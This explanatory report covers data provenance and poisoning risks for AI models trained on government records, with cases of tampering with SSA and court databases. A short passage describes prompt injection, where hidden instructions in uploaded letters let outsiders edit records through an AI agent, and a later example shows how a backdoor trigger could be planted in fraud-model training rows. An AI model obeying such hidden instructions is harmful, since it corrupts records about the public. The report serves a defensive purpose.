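# Data provenance controls for AI systems trained on government administrative records

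## How do government records become training data, and who can change them on the way?

Data provenance controls are the measures an organisation uses to establish where its data came from, who has handled it and whether anyone has changed it. They can be clerical, such as a list of suppliers with a named person responsible for each, or cryptographic. They matter to governments because many now train AI systems on records about their own residents. Many offices and companies handle those records before a model is trained on them, and anyone who can alter the records can alter what the model learns.

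An administrative record is one that an agency makes to run a programme, such as a benefit claim, a tax return, a death report, a licence or a note of a police stop. Because agencies do not make these records for research or to train models, a clerk who enters a death to stop a pension has no reason to consider whether the entry will suit a statistical model five years later.

Training means fitting a model to examples. With administrative records, the examples usually form a table in which each row stands for one person, claim or payment. Most columns hold facts known at the time, and one holds the label, which is the outcome the model has to predict, such as "fraudulent" or "eligible". Training software adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels about as closely as they can. The software has nothing else to compare the table with, so if the table lists a living woman as dead,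 the model learns from that error.

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or deleting training data so that a model learns something false. A poisoned record is one that somebody altered or inserted for that purpose. Only the purpose distinguishes it from an honest error, because a clerk who accidentally types 1953 for 1935 leaves the same row as one who was bribed to do it. Fraud falls between the two. A claimant who invents a rent payment lies deliberately, but wants the money and has probably never thought about a model. The lie is therefore not poisoning, though it may end up in a training table and do similar damage.

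An investigator cannot settle the matter from the row alone and has to look at its history. Provenance is the account of where data came from and who is responsible for it. Lineage is the part of that account that lists each step at which somebody copied, joined or changed the data. Integrity means that nobody has changed the data without authority, not that the data is true. If a funeral home reports the wrong man dead and every later office copies the report faithfully, the report still has integrity even though it is wrong.

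### AI systems that learn from such records

One example is a fraud model used by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can request an advance before their first payment, and some of those requests are fraudulent. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, a classifier estimates the probability of fraud for each request and refers the riskiest to an employee, who approves or declines them. DWP trained the model on the characteristics of past claims, with the outcomes of past advances as labels. It has used the model since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that staff rejected about 7,000 flagged requests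 over three years, worth less than £5 million. That direct effect looks modest beside the 1.4 million advances DWP paid in 2024–25. The IMA, a watchdog for citizens' rights, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and closed the matter in August 2026 without further action, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

DWP employees who review requests also create training data. An employee's decision on a request becomes an outcome, and DWP uses such outcomes as labels when it retrains the model, which it does if performance falls or a fairness check finds disparities. As a useful precaution against reviewers simply repeating the model's score, DWP mixes a control group of requests in with the high-risk ones and does not tell employees that a model produced the referral.

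Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a model to score reports of suspected child abuse and neglect since August 2016. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes how the model draws on the county's data warehouse and gives call screeners a score to weigh alongside their own judgement. A team led from Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand won the contract to build it, so the model builders were outside both the county and the agencies that made the records. The county now describes the score as the likelihood of harm to a child within two years. The training label was narrower, at least in the version described in the county's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). It recorded whether the child later went into foster care. Officials and courts decide on foster placements, so if they become quicker to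 remove children, the labels change even if children's safety stays the same.

Foresight, in England, is a much larger model with a less certain future. Researchers in London trained it to predict the next event in a patient's medical history, using de-identified records of about 57 million people. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* counts over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types between November 2018 and December 2023. In 2025 a joint committee of two doctors' bodies objected that nobody had told it that family-doctor data collected for Covid-19 research had gone into the model, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). The dispute was about provenance and permission, and nobody alleged that the records were false. NHS England paused the project. It had not resumed by the second half of 2026, when the campaign group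 medConfidential wrote in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that the team had never asked for any output to be checked for release from the secure environment.

Denmark and the Netherlands keep population registers that cover nearly every resident, and researchers there have used them to train models at national scale. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes the Danish model life2vec, a neural network trained on registry data about six million people to predict mortality and other outcomes. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest to predict which residents of the Netherlands aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. The best model using the registers reached an F1 of 0.59, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Of the people it predicted would have a child, 55 percent did. These research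 projects have better labels than DWP's or Allegheny's, because a recorded event such as a birth leaves little room for an official's opinion about whether it happened.

### The path of a death report

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement, survivor and disability benefits, so it needs to know when people die. *Numident Verification Systems*, an August 2026 audit by SSA's independent internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, describes in unusual detail what happens to a death report at the agency.

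A death report begins with people outside the Social Security Administration (SSA). A relative gives the dead person's details to a funeral home, or a hospital or coroner's office takes them from its own files, and an employee types them in. These employees can check the name, date of birth and Social Security number against SSA's data before the official report is sent. The states, New York City, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the Northern Mariana Islands then send dates of death electronically to SSA, which sees only what arrives. Before that, a member of the public can supply a false fact, a clerk can mistype one or make one up, and the sending agency can add, change or fail to send a report.

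When a death report arrives, software called the Death Information Processing System compares its SSN, name and date of birth with the Numident, SSA's master file of everyone who has ever had an SSN. The Numident lists each person's name, date and place of birth, sex, parents' names and, where applicable, date of death. This comparison is a form of record linkage, which means deciding whether records in different databases describe the same person. If the details agree closely enough, SSA's software writes the date of death into the Numident and updates the payment record, with no employee involved. If they don't agree, the system posts no death and alerts nobody. The linkage software, and whoever sets its rules, can therefore attach a record to the wrong person or drop it. SSA employees can also add or remove a date of death by hand, and a separate audit has found such corrections without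 supporting documents.

Agencies then share the records. The Treasury Department's Do Not Pay service lets federal agencies and states check people before sending them money. FedScoop's *Social Security database added to Treasury's fraud-checking system* reports that Treasury added the Numident to the service in 2026 to confirm names, SSNs and dates of birth in federally funded health and income programmes. Do Not Pay users already had SSA's death data under a three-year pilot, and a new law made that sharing permanent. A mistake at SSA now reaches more places. The copies also differ. SSA leaves state death reports out of the Death Master File it sells to the public because the law restricts their disclosure, so a bank using the public file has a shorter list of deaths than SSA has.

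Each new copy of a record gives more people access to it. SSA's former chief data officer alleged in a whistleblower complaint, which FedScoop also describes, that representatives of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had uploaded the Numident to a "vulnerable" custom cloud environment. The complaint concerned exposure of personal data, not alteration, but a database's administrators can usually change its data as well as read it, and so can a hosting contractor. Official documents may not list everyone who has access. *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data* (Stan, 2026) reports that the health service's documents had failed to disclose that staff at Palantir, a software company that runs a platform for it, could see identifiable patient records. The admission covered only their ability to view the records, not whether they could change them.

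Suppose, finally, that an agency trains a model to flag improper payments. Its model builders create one row for each monthly payment and use an ordinary method to label it, marking a payment improper if its date falls after the payee's recorded date of death. A false death record would cause proper payments to be labeled improper, and a missing one would cause improper payments to be labeled proper. In a disguised example from the inspector general, the death system rejected a report in January 2023 because it had "Jinnie" where the Numident had "Ginnie". SSA had added the death by March 2026, after the auditors raised the case, and was trying to recover about $46,908. In the agency's table, that one-letter mismatch could have produced about three dozen false labels.

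The model builder can do as much damage as anyone earlier in the chain by discarding rows with missing values, merging rows that look like duplicates or writing a poor rule for assigning labels. Some agencies also pay a contractor to read case files and label each one as fraud or not fraud. The contractor's staff write the labels the model is trained to predict, though they may never work in the original database.

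AI agents can now change records too. An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses other software to carry out a task in several steps, and it is well suited to office work such as filling in forms, summarising letters and amending case files. An agent writes with the permissions of some account, and if that account is a caseworker's, the database may show the caseworker as the author of every change the agent makes. Agents also read what the public sends in. If an agent does not reliably distinguish a document's contents from instructions it should follow, someone with no right to edit a record can in effect edit it by hiding an instruction in an uploaded letter. Even without malice, an agent that misunderstands a field can repeat the mistake across thousands of files before a person looks at one.

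### Where matching fails

Of these points, the matching step has the best figures. SSA had over 3,400 data-exchange agreements as of 2026 and expects the workload to grow by about 10 percent a year. Under some agreements, SSA only sends data out, and some need no comparison with the Numident. For the four systems with available figures, the SSA Office of the Inspector General counted 13.9 billion transactions in fiscal years 2021 to 2025. Of these, 1.3 billion (9 percent) produced no match.

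| SSA system | Examples of what passes through it | Transactions | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Exchange and Verifications Online | advance checks by funeral homes and hospitals; foster-care reports | 4.0 billion | 2% |
| Death Information Processing System | state death reports | 17 million | 12% |
| Enumeration Verification System | prisoner reports; departures from the country | 8.4 billion | 13% |
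| SSN Name Validation System | wages; self-employment income | 1.5 billion | 4% |

The systems apply different rules. Different parts of SSA built and ran them separately, and the people responsible could not explain most of the differences. One system checks parents' names and another does not, and they compare different numbers of characters in a name. A report about "Johnson" can fail in one system because the Numident has "Smith Johnson", when it would have passed in another. The systems also handle failed matches differently. An unmatched prisoner report goes onto a list for employees to work through, an unmatched wage report goes into a suspense file that SSA tries again later, and an unmatched state death report gets no further processing. SSA staff had known since at least July 2015 that the Enumeration Verification System could not match surnames of exactly seven characters, but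 SSA had still not fixed this by August 2025.

The audit cannot show how many of the 1.3 billion reports SSA should have accepted, because the auditors chose their sample of 30 unmatched reports by judgement. Of those 30, 26 would have matched under the rules SSA gives its employees for checking by hand, 22 under rules like those of a sister system, and all 30 under at least one of the methods tried. The auditors also had SSA rerun 300 unmatched wage reports through a program with looser matching rules. Seven matched, about 2 percent, which the auditors use to illustrate that over a million of the 52 million suspended wage reports might have been matched immediately. But four of the seven were among ten wage reports the auditors had selected by hand. Without those ten, the rate is 3 in 290, or about 1 percent. That would come to roughly half a million reports, which still means many people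 with missing wages.

The auditors recommend loosening the matching rules, up to a point. Matching software of the kind they tested gives each pair of names a confidence score. It may count the single-letter changes needed to turn one name into the other, compare how the names sound, or split them into words so that "Doe Jane" matches "Jane Doe". The agency picks a threshold and accepts every pair that scores above it. If the threshold is high, the software rejects some true reports because of a nickname or a misspelling, and that data is lost. Lowering the threshold recovers some of these reports, but the software also starts to accept names that are merely similar. For example, Maria and Mario differ by one letter, and they may be twins with the same surname and birthday and perhaps SSNs that differ by one digit. If the software mistakes Mario for Maria, his death is entered on her record.

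When SSA misses a death, it keeps paying benefits and may have to recover the money years later. When it records a death against the wrong person, that person can lose their benefits, and banks may close their account or refuse them credit. Suppose a looser rule matched 99 percent of the roughly 2 million unmatched death reports to the right person and the rest to the wrong one. SSA would record about 20,000 living people as dead. The rule might be the wrong choice despite its 99 percent accuracy, depending on how SSA weighs an overpayment against a stopped pension. SSA had no risk assessments to show the auditors for any of these systems.

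Neither mistake is random noise in a training table. Compound surnames and unfamiliar name orders are more common in some communities than in others, so strict matching will tend to lose more of their records, and a model will learn about those people only from the records that remain. The Dutch contest shows how much missing records can matter. Sivak and colleagues also ran it on a survey, where 22 percent of the people with known outcomes had had a child. When they used the registers to fill in missing outcomes in the training data, the share there fell to 15 percent, because the people whose outcomes had been missing were less likely to have had a child. The best model's F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.68.

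The auditors looked for missed matches, meaning valid reports that SSA's software had rejected. They describe no attempts to deceive SSA, though people have tampered with government databases elsewhere. They also did not check whether the 12.6 billion matched transactions were accurate. SSA calls a report "verified" when its details identify a person on file, whether or not what it states about that person is true. A false death report with the right name, SSN and date of birth would therefore count as verified.

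But an attacker could also use these findings. Someone who knows three facts about a person and can send reports may be able to put a false death on that person's record. Keeping a true death off the record looks even easier for anyone who can edit the report before it is sent, because a small accidental misspelling has already done this without triggering an alert. Looser matching would make it harder to hide a true death with a misspelling, but somewhat easier to attach a false death to someone's record. No matching threshold prevents both attacks, which is one reason to want evidence of where a report came from as well as a better comparison of names.

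### How these records differ from web data

Much of the public discussion of poisoned training data concerns web text that companies collect to train large language models. Some of that text comes from governments. In *Methods to assess the UK government's current role as a data provider*, Majithia and Simperl (2024) made language models "forget" a set of British government web pages about welfare, then asked them 18 questions about benefits. They concluded that government websites are important to such models, while the datasets on the government's open-data portal are not. Because the pages were public, they could run the test from outside government using text from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, and anyone can repeat it.

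Careful developers treat web text with suspicion because anyone can put up a web page. Fewer people can write to a benefits database, since doing so requires a job, a contract, a stolen password or at least a claim of their own. This restriction protects the records, but it also leads everyone downstream to trust the few who can write to them. SSA's software acts on a matched death without human review, and Renata Miskell, a Treasury official quoted by FedScoop, told lawmakers that Do Not Pay lacked the ability "to ping authoritative federal databases". Once an agency regards a database as authoritative, it has little reason to ask how a particular entry got there.

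Outsiders can rarely check the training data themselves. DWP's transparency record has nine entries on the data used to develop its model, covering such things as quantity, cleaning, collection and access. DWP withheld eight of them under the law-enforcement exemption in Britain's freedom of information law. The secrecy is defensible, since fraudsters would like to know what the model looks for, but it also prevents researchers from testing whether the training data is sound. With Foresight, even the list of datasets is in dispute. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* argues that a dataset on ethnicity is missing from the researchers' published list, and that nobody outside can tell whether they used it. medConfidential fiercely opposes the project, but outsiders can't settle the point, whereas NHS England could do so from its access records.

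The people described in the records can catch some errors. A pensioner whom SSA has wrongly declared dead will find out quickly and complain. But people have little reason to report errors or changes that benefit them, such as a dead relative's pension that is still arriving or a fraud marker that a caseworker has quietly removed from their file. Patients cannot check de-identified data at all, because they cannot find their own row. The agency itself may be little better placed than the public to catch problems. The inspector general's auditors found that SSA did not keep complete lists of its data exchange partners or copies of the agreements, and they could not confirm that anyone had identified every outside party sending data through the matching systems.

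## Which government databases are known to have been tampered with?

Outsiders, contractors and clerks have all changed government records without authorization, and several have gone to prison for it. Officials ordered other changes, and people dispute whether those changes were lawful and whether the new entries are true. Official changes are a harder problem for anyone training a model on the records, because the login, approval and log entry can all be in order even when the record is false.

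### Intruders

SSA's matching rules leave room for false death reports like the one Jesse Kipf filed in Hawaii in January 2023. Kipf, a Kentucky man who owed more than $116,000 in child support, logged in to the state's death registry with a doctor's username and password. He opened a case for his own death, named himself as the medical certifier and certified the death with the doctor's digital signature. According to the US attorney's office that prosecuted him, many government databases then listed him as dead. Mandiant, a security company, alerted Hawaii that month that someone had taken over the account, which had stayed open after the doctor left a hospital job in 2021. Kipf pleaded guilty, and in August 2024 a judge sentenced him to 81 months in prison for crimes that included breaking into other states' death registries.

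Kipf falsified only one death, his own. Because he reported his real name and date of birth, a program that compared those details with the files would have found nothing wrong. He needed only one forgotten account in one state to spread the false death record well beyond that state.

On 19 December 2024, intruders disabled state registers run by Ukraine's Ministry of Justice, including those for births, marriages, deaths, property and companies. The government noticed at once because the services stopped. Olha Stefanishyna, then deputy prime minister and justice minister, blamed Russia, and Ukraine's security service opened a criminal investigation. A pro-Russian group called XakNet claimed to have deleted the data and its backups. Ukrainian officials said they still had backups, and they restored the registers over the following weeks.

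Anyone who later trains a model on those registers would want to know how the ministry restored them. A restored register contains only what was in its last good backup, so clerks have to re-enter any later changes. The ministry also has to confirm that the intruders had not altered any rows before it made that backup, though there is no public evidence that they had.

Confirmed cases of intruders secretly editing a government register are much rarer than thefts and deletions. Perhaps few intruders want to edit records, since they can sell stolen data or attract publicity by destroying a register, or perhaps the edits go unnoticed. Either explanation would account for the small number of confirmed cases, so that number is weak evidence that the registers have not been tampered with.

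### Contractors and staff

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, brothers from Virginia, worked for a company in Washington that supplied software and services to more than 45 federal agencies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. Both had been to prison after courts sentenced Muneeb to 39 months and Sohaib to 24 a decade earlier, CyberScoop reports. When the company discovered Sohaib's felony conviction, it fired both men in a remote meeting on 18 February 2025, evidently without first cutting off all their access.

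According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the indictment, Muneeb then deleted about 96 databases of government information. Many held files on freedom-of-information requests, and some held sensitive investigative files. About a minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) database, he allegedly asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. The brothers also allegedly talked about cleaning out their house before the police searched it. A federal jury has since convicted Sohaib on charges relating to the deletions, the Justice Department announced.

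Sohaib's access earlier that month is closer to what a poisoner would need. On 1 February, more than two weeks before he was fired, he queried a database belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job-discrimination complaints. He obtained the plaintext password of a person who had filed a complaint and passed it to his brother. Prosecutors do not describe any change to a complaint. The query did not interrupt any service, and they do not mention it setting off an alarm. An account that can delete a database can usually edit its rows too, and an edit is as hard to notice as a query.

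Clerks who sell changes to records also go unnoticed, sometimes for years. Jose Lopez Jr., a clerk at Orange County Superior Court in California, took bribes to alter the outcomes of traffic and drink-driving cases in the court's computer records. Some of his entries falsely showed that defendants had pleaded guilty to lesser charges or served their sentences. Federal prosecutors counted more than 1,000 such cases between 2010 and 2015, and in 2017 a judge sentenced him to more than 11 years in prison.

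Munir Patel, a clerk at Redbridge Magistrates' Court in London, took £500 to keep a traffic offence off the court's database. Prosecutors believed he had helped about 50 offenders over more than a year. A newspaper, *The Sun*, exposed him by secretly filming him. In November 2011 he became the first person sentenced under Britain's Bribery Act, receiving six years for bribery and misconduct in public office.

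A record can also be false when it is first entered. Examiners in a Massachusetts State Police unit gave passing scores to applicants for commercial driving licences who had failed the test or had not taken all of it. In May 2025, a federal jury convicted Gary Cederquist, the sergeant who had been in charge of the unit, whose rewards included a snowblower. Entering scores was the examiners' job, and nobody altered the scores afterwards, so comparing an old copy of the licensing database with a new one would not reveal the false scores.

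None of these clerks and examiners is known to have had AI models in mind. Their tampering could still bias training data, because the buyers had money and knew whom to ask, so they were not a random sample of drivers. A model trained on Orange County's files to predict reoffending would have learned that people like the buyers had cleaner histories than they really did.

### Living immigrants in SSA's death file

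The most detailed account of an official change comes from Jeremiah Schofield, a senior executive who retired from SSA in October 2025 after 25 years there. It concerns SSA's master file, the Numident, and the Death Master File that SSA draws from it. Two Democratic senators, Blumenthal and Warren (2026), attached his disclosure to a letter demanding answers from a member of DOGE. Schofield's lawyers wrote the disclosure as advocates, partly from the accounts of anonymous colleagues, but Schofield also made a sworn declaration, and the press had reported the central event in April 2025.

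Around 7 April 2025, Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, asked SSA to stop convicted criminals and suspected terrorists who were in the country illegally from using their Social Security numbers. DHS supplied a list of more than 6,000 people and asked SSA to enter dates of death for them. Schofield's office refused. DHS had sent no evidence that anyone on the list had died, and SSA's lawyers agreed with him that such entries would be illegal. Someone in the office of Scott Coulter, the chief information officer, entered the dates instead. Coulter had come to the agency with DOGE and, according to the disclosure, told his staff that the White House was calling him about the list.

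Employees first checked the list in about a day and flagged around 40 people for discrepancies, such as a name and date of birth that did not match the SSN. Like SSA's automated matching, this check could confirm that DHS had identified a real person but not that the person was dead. Everyone entered as dead received the same date of death, 8 March 2025, a month before DHS made its request. SSA's software copied the deaths into the Death Master File overnight.

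Schofield's office learned what had happened when field offices called to ask what to do about people who were listed as dead but were plainly alive. SSA removed the death dates months later, and Schofield does not know who gave the order. White House officials had told reporters that the people on the list were on a terrorism watchlist or had FBI criminal records. According to press reports cited in the disclosure, SSA employees looked up some of the youngest, including a 13-year-old, and found no sign of any crime.

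Leland Dudek, the acting commissioner at the time, has defended the decision. In The Washington Post's *Trump officials planned to mark 2.7 million living people as dead*, he said that he too had heard concerns about its legality. He responded by renaming the file to refer to ineligibility instead of death, since in his view death is one way of being ineligible. He was blunter in an email that, according to Truthout's *Trump Admin Lists Many Living Immigrants as Dead in Social Security Database*, referred to terminating the immigrants' financial lives.

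The new name might help in a legal argument, but it does little to fix the data, because banks and agencies that use the file still treat an entry as a death. A model builder who copied the file in the summer of 2025 would have found one column of dates for both people who had died and people whom DHS wanted to exclude, with nothing in the column to separate them. In the payments table imagined earlier, any proper payment to someone in the second group after 8 March would have been labelled improper.

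DHS sent a second list, of 2.7 million people, in late April. Schofield and a colleague looked up a random sample of 25. None was dead, and the large majority were US citizens or lawful permanent residents. Only two seemed to need further checks on whether they were in the country illegally. If 12 percent of the people on the list had been dead, a random sample of 25 would have included none of them only about 4 percent of the time. A sample this small cannot rule out that a couple of hundred thousand people on the list had died, but it makes it very unlikely that most had, which was enough for the decision at hand.

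Schofield refused to enter the deaths, and his team proposed a "special indicator" code instead. The code would have flagged a question about a person's SSN to users of the data, and the person would have had to visit an office to resolve it. This would still have burdened many people with every right to their number, but it would have avoided entering dates of death for living people.

The main evidence for the purpose of the larger list is Schofield's account of one telephone call in May 2025. A colleague called Jon Koval, a DOGE associate who had moved to DHS, and put him on speakerphone without telling him that others were listening. Koval allegedly said that people listed as dead would either leave the country or go to an SSA office, where the authorities could arrest them. Koval did not respond to The Washington Post's request for comment. Nobody has suggested that the aim was to mislead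 an AI model, so even the false entries that SSA did make are not data poisoning.

Newsweek's *Social Security Denies Claim It Falsely Classified 2.7M People as Dead* reports that SSA denied putting the 2.7 million names in the Death Master File. The denial is compatible with the disclosure, since Schofield also believed that SSA had not added them by the time he left. FedScoop's *SSA hasn’t marked living people as dead in database, commissioner says* (2026) reports a broader denial by Commissioner Frank Bisignano at a congressional hearing on 10 June 2026. Asked whether SSA had "knowingly" added living people to the file, he said it had not "from the day I've been here". Bisignano took office in May 2025, about a month after the 6,000 entries were made, so his answer does not cover them.

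Schofield's lawyers argue the entries violated SSA's own regulations and the Privacy Act, the federal law on agencies' records about individuals. They also say the work violated a court order that then barred DOGE staff from seeing identifiable SSA data. The Supreme Court lifted that bar in June 2025. Neither the disclosure nor the press reports mention criminal charges against anyone over the false deaths.

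### SSA's larger corrections

In the same months, SSA was also adding dates of death for a different group, people whose recorded birth dates would make them impossibly old. The disclosure puts the number older than about 115 at over three million, while the headline of Fox Business' *Social Security conducting 'major' records cleanup* refers to seven million people listed as 120 or older. Practically all of them must be dead, and hardly anyone disputes that. But SSA had no evidence of when they died, so the dates it entered could be false even where the deaths were real. A table that labels payments by whether they came after a death depends on those dates.

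SSA's staff screened out risky records and proposed waiting two to four weeks after a test batch to see whether anyone came in to complain that their benefits had stopped. Dudek told them to go ahead without waiting. Under earlier leadership, SSA had declined to do this work and told its auditors that it posed a significant risk of recording incorrect deaths.

The effort had grown by October 2026, and the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive clean-up in the agency's 91 years. Much of the work concerns citizenship and relies on SAVE, a DHS service that agencies use to check a person's immigration or citizenship status.

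| Change to the Numident | Records | Where the new value came from | Progress by 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing date of death added | 17 million | SSA's own systems and State Department data | done |
| Missing citizenship information filled in | about 25 million | SAVE | done |
| Inaccurate citizenship status corrected | 8.5 million | not disclosed | under way |

Fox Business' *Social Security corrects nearly 50 million records in largest SSN cleanup* (2026) put the total at nearly 50 million, but this includes 8.5 million records that the Social Security Administration (SSA) was still correcting. SSA had finished about 42 million. Its claim to have corrected "nearly 15 percent of all active SSNs" also counts the unfinished records, if it calculated the percentage from the 330 million citizens it mentions. Three days later, according to EconoTimes' *Social Security Administration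 Says It Corrected Nearly 15% of Active SSNs* (2026), SSA described the clean-up as complete without mentioning the 8.5 million.

SSA has a good case that some of its records needed correcting. Bisignano calls the database the country's "books and records" and argues that accurate entries prevent fraud across federal programmes. In 2023 SSA's inspector general found 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no death information in the Numident, most of whom were presumably dead. Even opponents of the wider data-sharing programme describe poor records. CREW's *SSA flooded with public comments opposing data abuse* quotes legal-aid lawyers in Tennessee who have represented thousands of people in Social Security matters and often find SSA's citizenship and immigration entries inaccurate. Blank fields can also bias a training table, because people with missing data can differ systematically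 from everyone else, as the Dutch birth-prediction contest showed.

Critics mostly question the source of the new values. Soon after the announcement, Robles (2026) reported in *SSA ‘corrects’ millions of Social Security Number database files* that at least one group had concerns about the work. The privacy group EPIC and 12 other organisations had earlier called SAVE "error-ridden", and in July 2026 ABC News reported in *System that DHS is urging states to use to assess voter rolls* (2026) that some state officials had found faulty data in it. DHS has lowered its target for SAVE's accuracy from 99 to 97 percent, according to The Washington Times (2026). Measured accuracy fell from 99 percent in 2024 to 98 percent in 2025.

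An error rate of 2 percent across 25 million records would mean half a million people listed with the wrong citizenship. This is only a rough guide, because DHS measured how often its employees verified records correctly in manual reviews, and filling in millions of blanks by computer could produce more or fewer errors. SSA has not published an error rate for the new entries or said how many it checked by hand.

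Circular sourcing is also a risk. EPIC objected that DHS had linked SAVE to SSA's master files, so that SAVE could draw on the Numident while SSA was using SAVE to complete the Numident. If SAVE gives SSA a wrong citizenship status and later looks up the same person in SSA's file, the two records will match, and an official may take the match as confirmation even though both came from one source. SSA could resolve this concern by recording where SAVE obtained the answer for each of the 25 million entries.

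The Social Security Administration (SSA) has much stricter rules for changing a single person's record than any it has described for the bulk changes. Under its *Legal Names and Changes to the Numident* (2026), a person must apply and prove their identity to update an entry, and changes to fields such as citizenship also need supporting documents. Employees then add a new version of the record and keep the old one. They may correct the existing version only if the original paper application, or documents from an outside body such as a hospital, prove that somebody mistyped it. SSA has not explained publicly whether the October changes created new versions or replaced old ones. If it kept the old versions, an outside auditor could check all the bulk changes.

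### Renamed columns and reclassified crimes

Those rules for individual records also changed in May 2026 because of an executive order on sex and gender that President Trump signed in January 2025. SSA had first responded by forbidding changes to the sex field except to fix typing errors. It now allows changes that make the field reflect a person's sex at birth. The Numident's sex field therefore holds values that employees entered under several policies, which a model builder could not tell from the column name alone. The summary of SSA's notice to staff also instructs employees who change the field to update the person's benefit records, but the procedure below it instructs them not to. Two SSA databases could end up with different values for the same person, depending on which instruction employees follow.

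Other federal agencies also changed data under the same order. Janet Freilich, a law professor, and Aaron Kesselheim, a physician and lawyer, compared 232 federal health datasets modified in early 2025 with archived copies. They reported in *The Lancet* that July that agencies had substantially altered 114 of them. In 106 of these, the word "gender" had been changed to "sex". Only 15 of the 114 carried any notice of the change.

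If a survey asked people about their gender and the column heading now says "sex", the heading misdescribes what the figures measure. A researcher who joins that dataset to one that recorded sex at birth will treat two different questions as one. The agencies could reply that they were following a presidential order and that the numbers didn't change. But the missing notices do more harm than the new word, since a researcher who knew of the change could reverse it. Freilich and Kesselheim could detect it only because someone outside the government had kept the old copies.

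Police officers in Washington DC may have misclassified crimes when they first recorded them. In 2025 the police union alleged that supervisors had told officers to record serious crimes in less serious categories. For instance, a stabbing might be recorded as an injured person taken to hospital, which would leave it out of the daily crime count. The department had put one commander on leave over suspected changes to crime data. The matter became national news in August, when President Trump took control of the city's police and disputed the official figures, which showed violent crime falling.

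Federal prosecutors reviewed nearly 6,000 police reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. In December 2025 Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney, announced that officers had misclassified a significant number of reports, which made crime look lower than it was, but that the conduct did not justify criminal charges. Republicans on a House committee blamed pressure from the police chief, Pamela Smith, who denied telling anyone to manipulate figures and had already announced her resignation. Both the prosecutors and the House Republicans had a political interest in the answer, since the administration had cited high crime as its reason for taking over the police. Still, a prosecutor with a reason to show wrongdoing declined to charge anyone, which is fairly good evidence that deliberate misclassification was hard to distinguish from honest error. Officers have to judge which offence fits the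 facts, and a report looks the same whether or not pressure influenced that judgement.

### Whether altered records have reached a model

Policing is also the area where researchers have best documented how corrupt records reach a government model. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), by Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford, examines 13 US jurisdictions that used or developed predictive policing systems while under official investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal police practices. These systems estimate where crimes will happen or who will be involved. The paper uses "dirty data" to mean records that such police practices produced or distorted, including records based on planted evidence or false arrests and crime figures that officers deliberately manipulated.

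Chicago is the clearest example in "Dirty Data, Bad Predictions". Its police scored residents on their risk of being involved in a shooting, partly from arrest records, and federal investigators had found serious misconduct in the department that made the arrests. In New Orleans, the paper found an extremely high risk that data tainted by police misconduct had entered a model. It could not determine whether this had happened in Maricopa County, Arizona, because the agencies there had disclosed too little about their systems.

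The study shows that bad records were available to these models and, in Chicago, entered the system. It does not measure how much they changed the scores, which would have required retraining the system without them. Most of the conduct it covers was meant to target suspects or make the department look better, not to influence a model. The same is true of Connecticut, where auditors found traffic-stop records that matched no ticket in the court system.

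As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone altering government records to mislead a government's model. Nor have prosecutors or officials reported that any model was trained on the records that Kipf, the Akhters, Lopez or Patel changed, or on SSA's 6,000 false deaths. This is only slightly reassuring, because such a case would be hard to recognise. An investigator would have to show that someone changed the records on purpose, that the changed versions were in the table on the day the agency trained its model, and that the model's decisions would have been different without them. The second point is nearly impossible for an outsider to prove if the agency withholds its training data, and few agencies keep the exact table long enough to test the third.

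Correcting a database can also hide evidence of tampering. When SSA removed the 6,000 dates of death, the Numident became accurate again for those people, but any copy a model builder had made in the meantime still contained the false dates. An auditor who later compared the model's odd decisions with the official record would find no errors there.

Prosecutors have no reason to check whether anyone has trained a model on falsified records. To convict Lopez, they had to prove that he took money to falsify court files, and whether the files were used to train a model did not affect the charge.

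## What can a few false records do to a model?

The court cases that Jose Lopez falsified were a lot for one clerk, but they would be a tiny share of a large training table. Whether so few records can change a model depends on the attacker's aim and the kind of model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by aim. Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model less accurate in general. Targeted poisoning changes the predictions for chosen cases and leaves the others unchanged. A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model err only when a chosen pattern, called a trigger, is present.

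Six invented requests for a benefit advance show the difference.

| Request | Weeks at current address | Amount requested | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | £900 | fraudulent |
| B | 3 | £800 | fraudulent |
| C | 5 | £900 | fraudulent |
| D | 26 | £500 | genuine |
| E | 30 | £400 | genuine |
| F | 40 | £300 | genuine |

Someone who wanted to ruin the model would flip labels throughout the table until the model could no longer tell fraudulent requests from genuine ones. The agency would probably notice, because the model would do badly on everyone. A fraudster who wants £800 and has been at an address for four weeks only needs to change the model's output for that one request. To plant a backdoor, an attacker might add several rows whose amounts end in the same unusual number of pence and label them all genuine. The model would then classify any request for an amount with that ending as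 genuine and treat all other requests as before.

### How one label moves a decision

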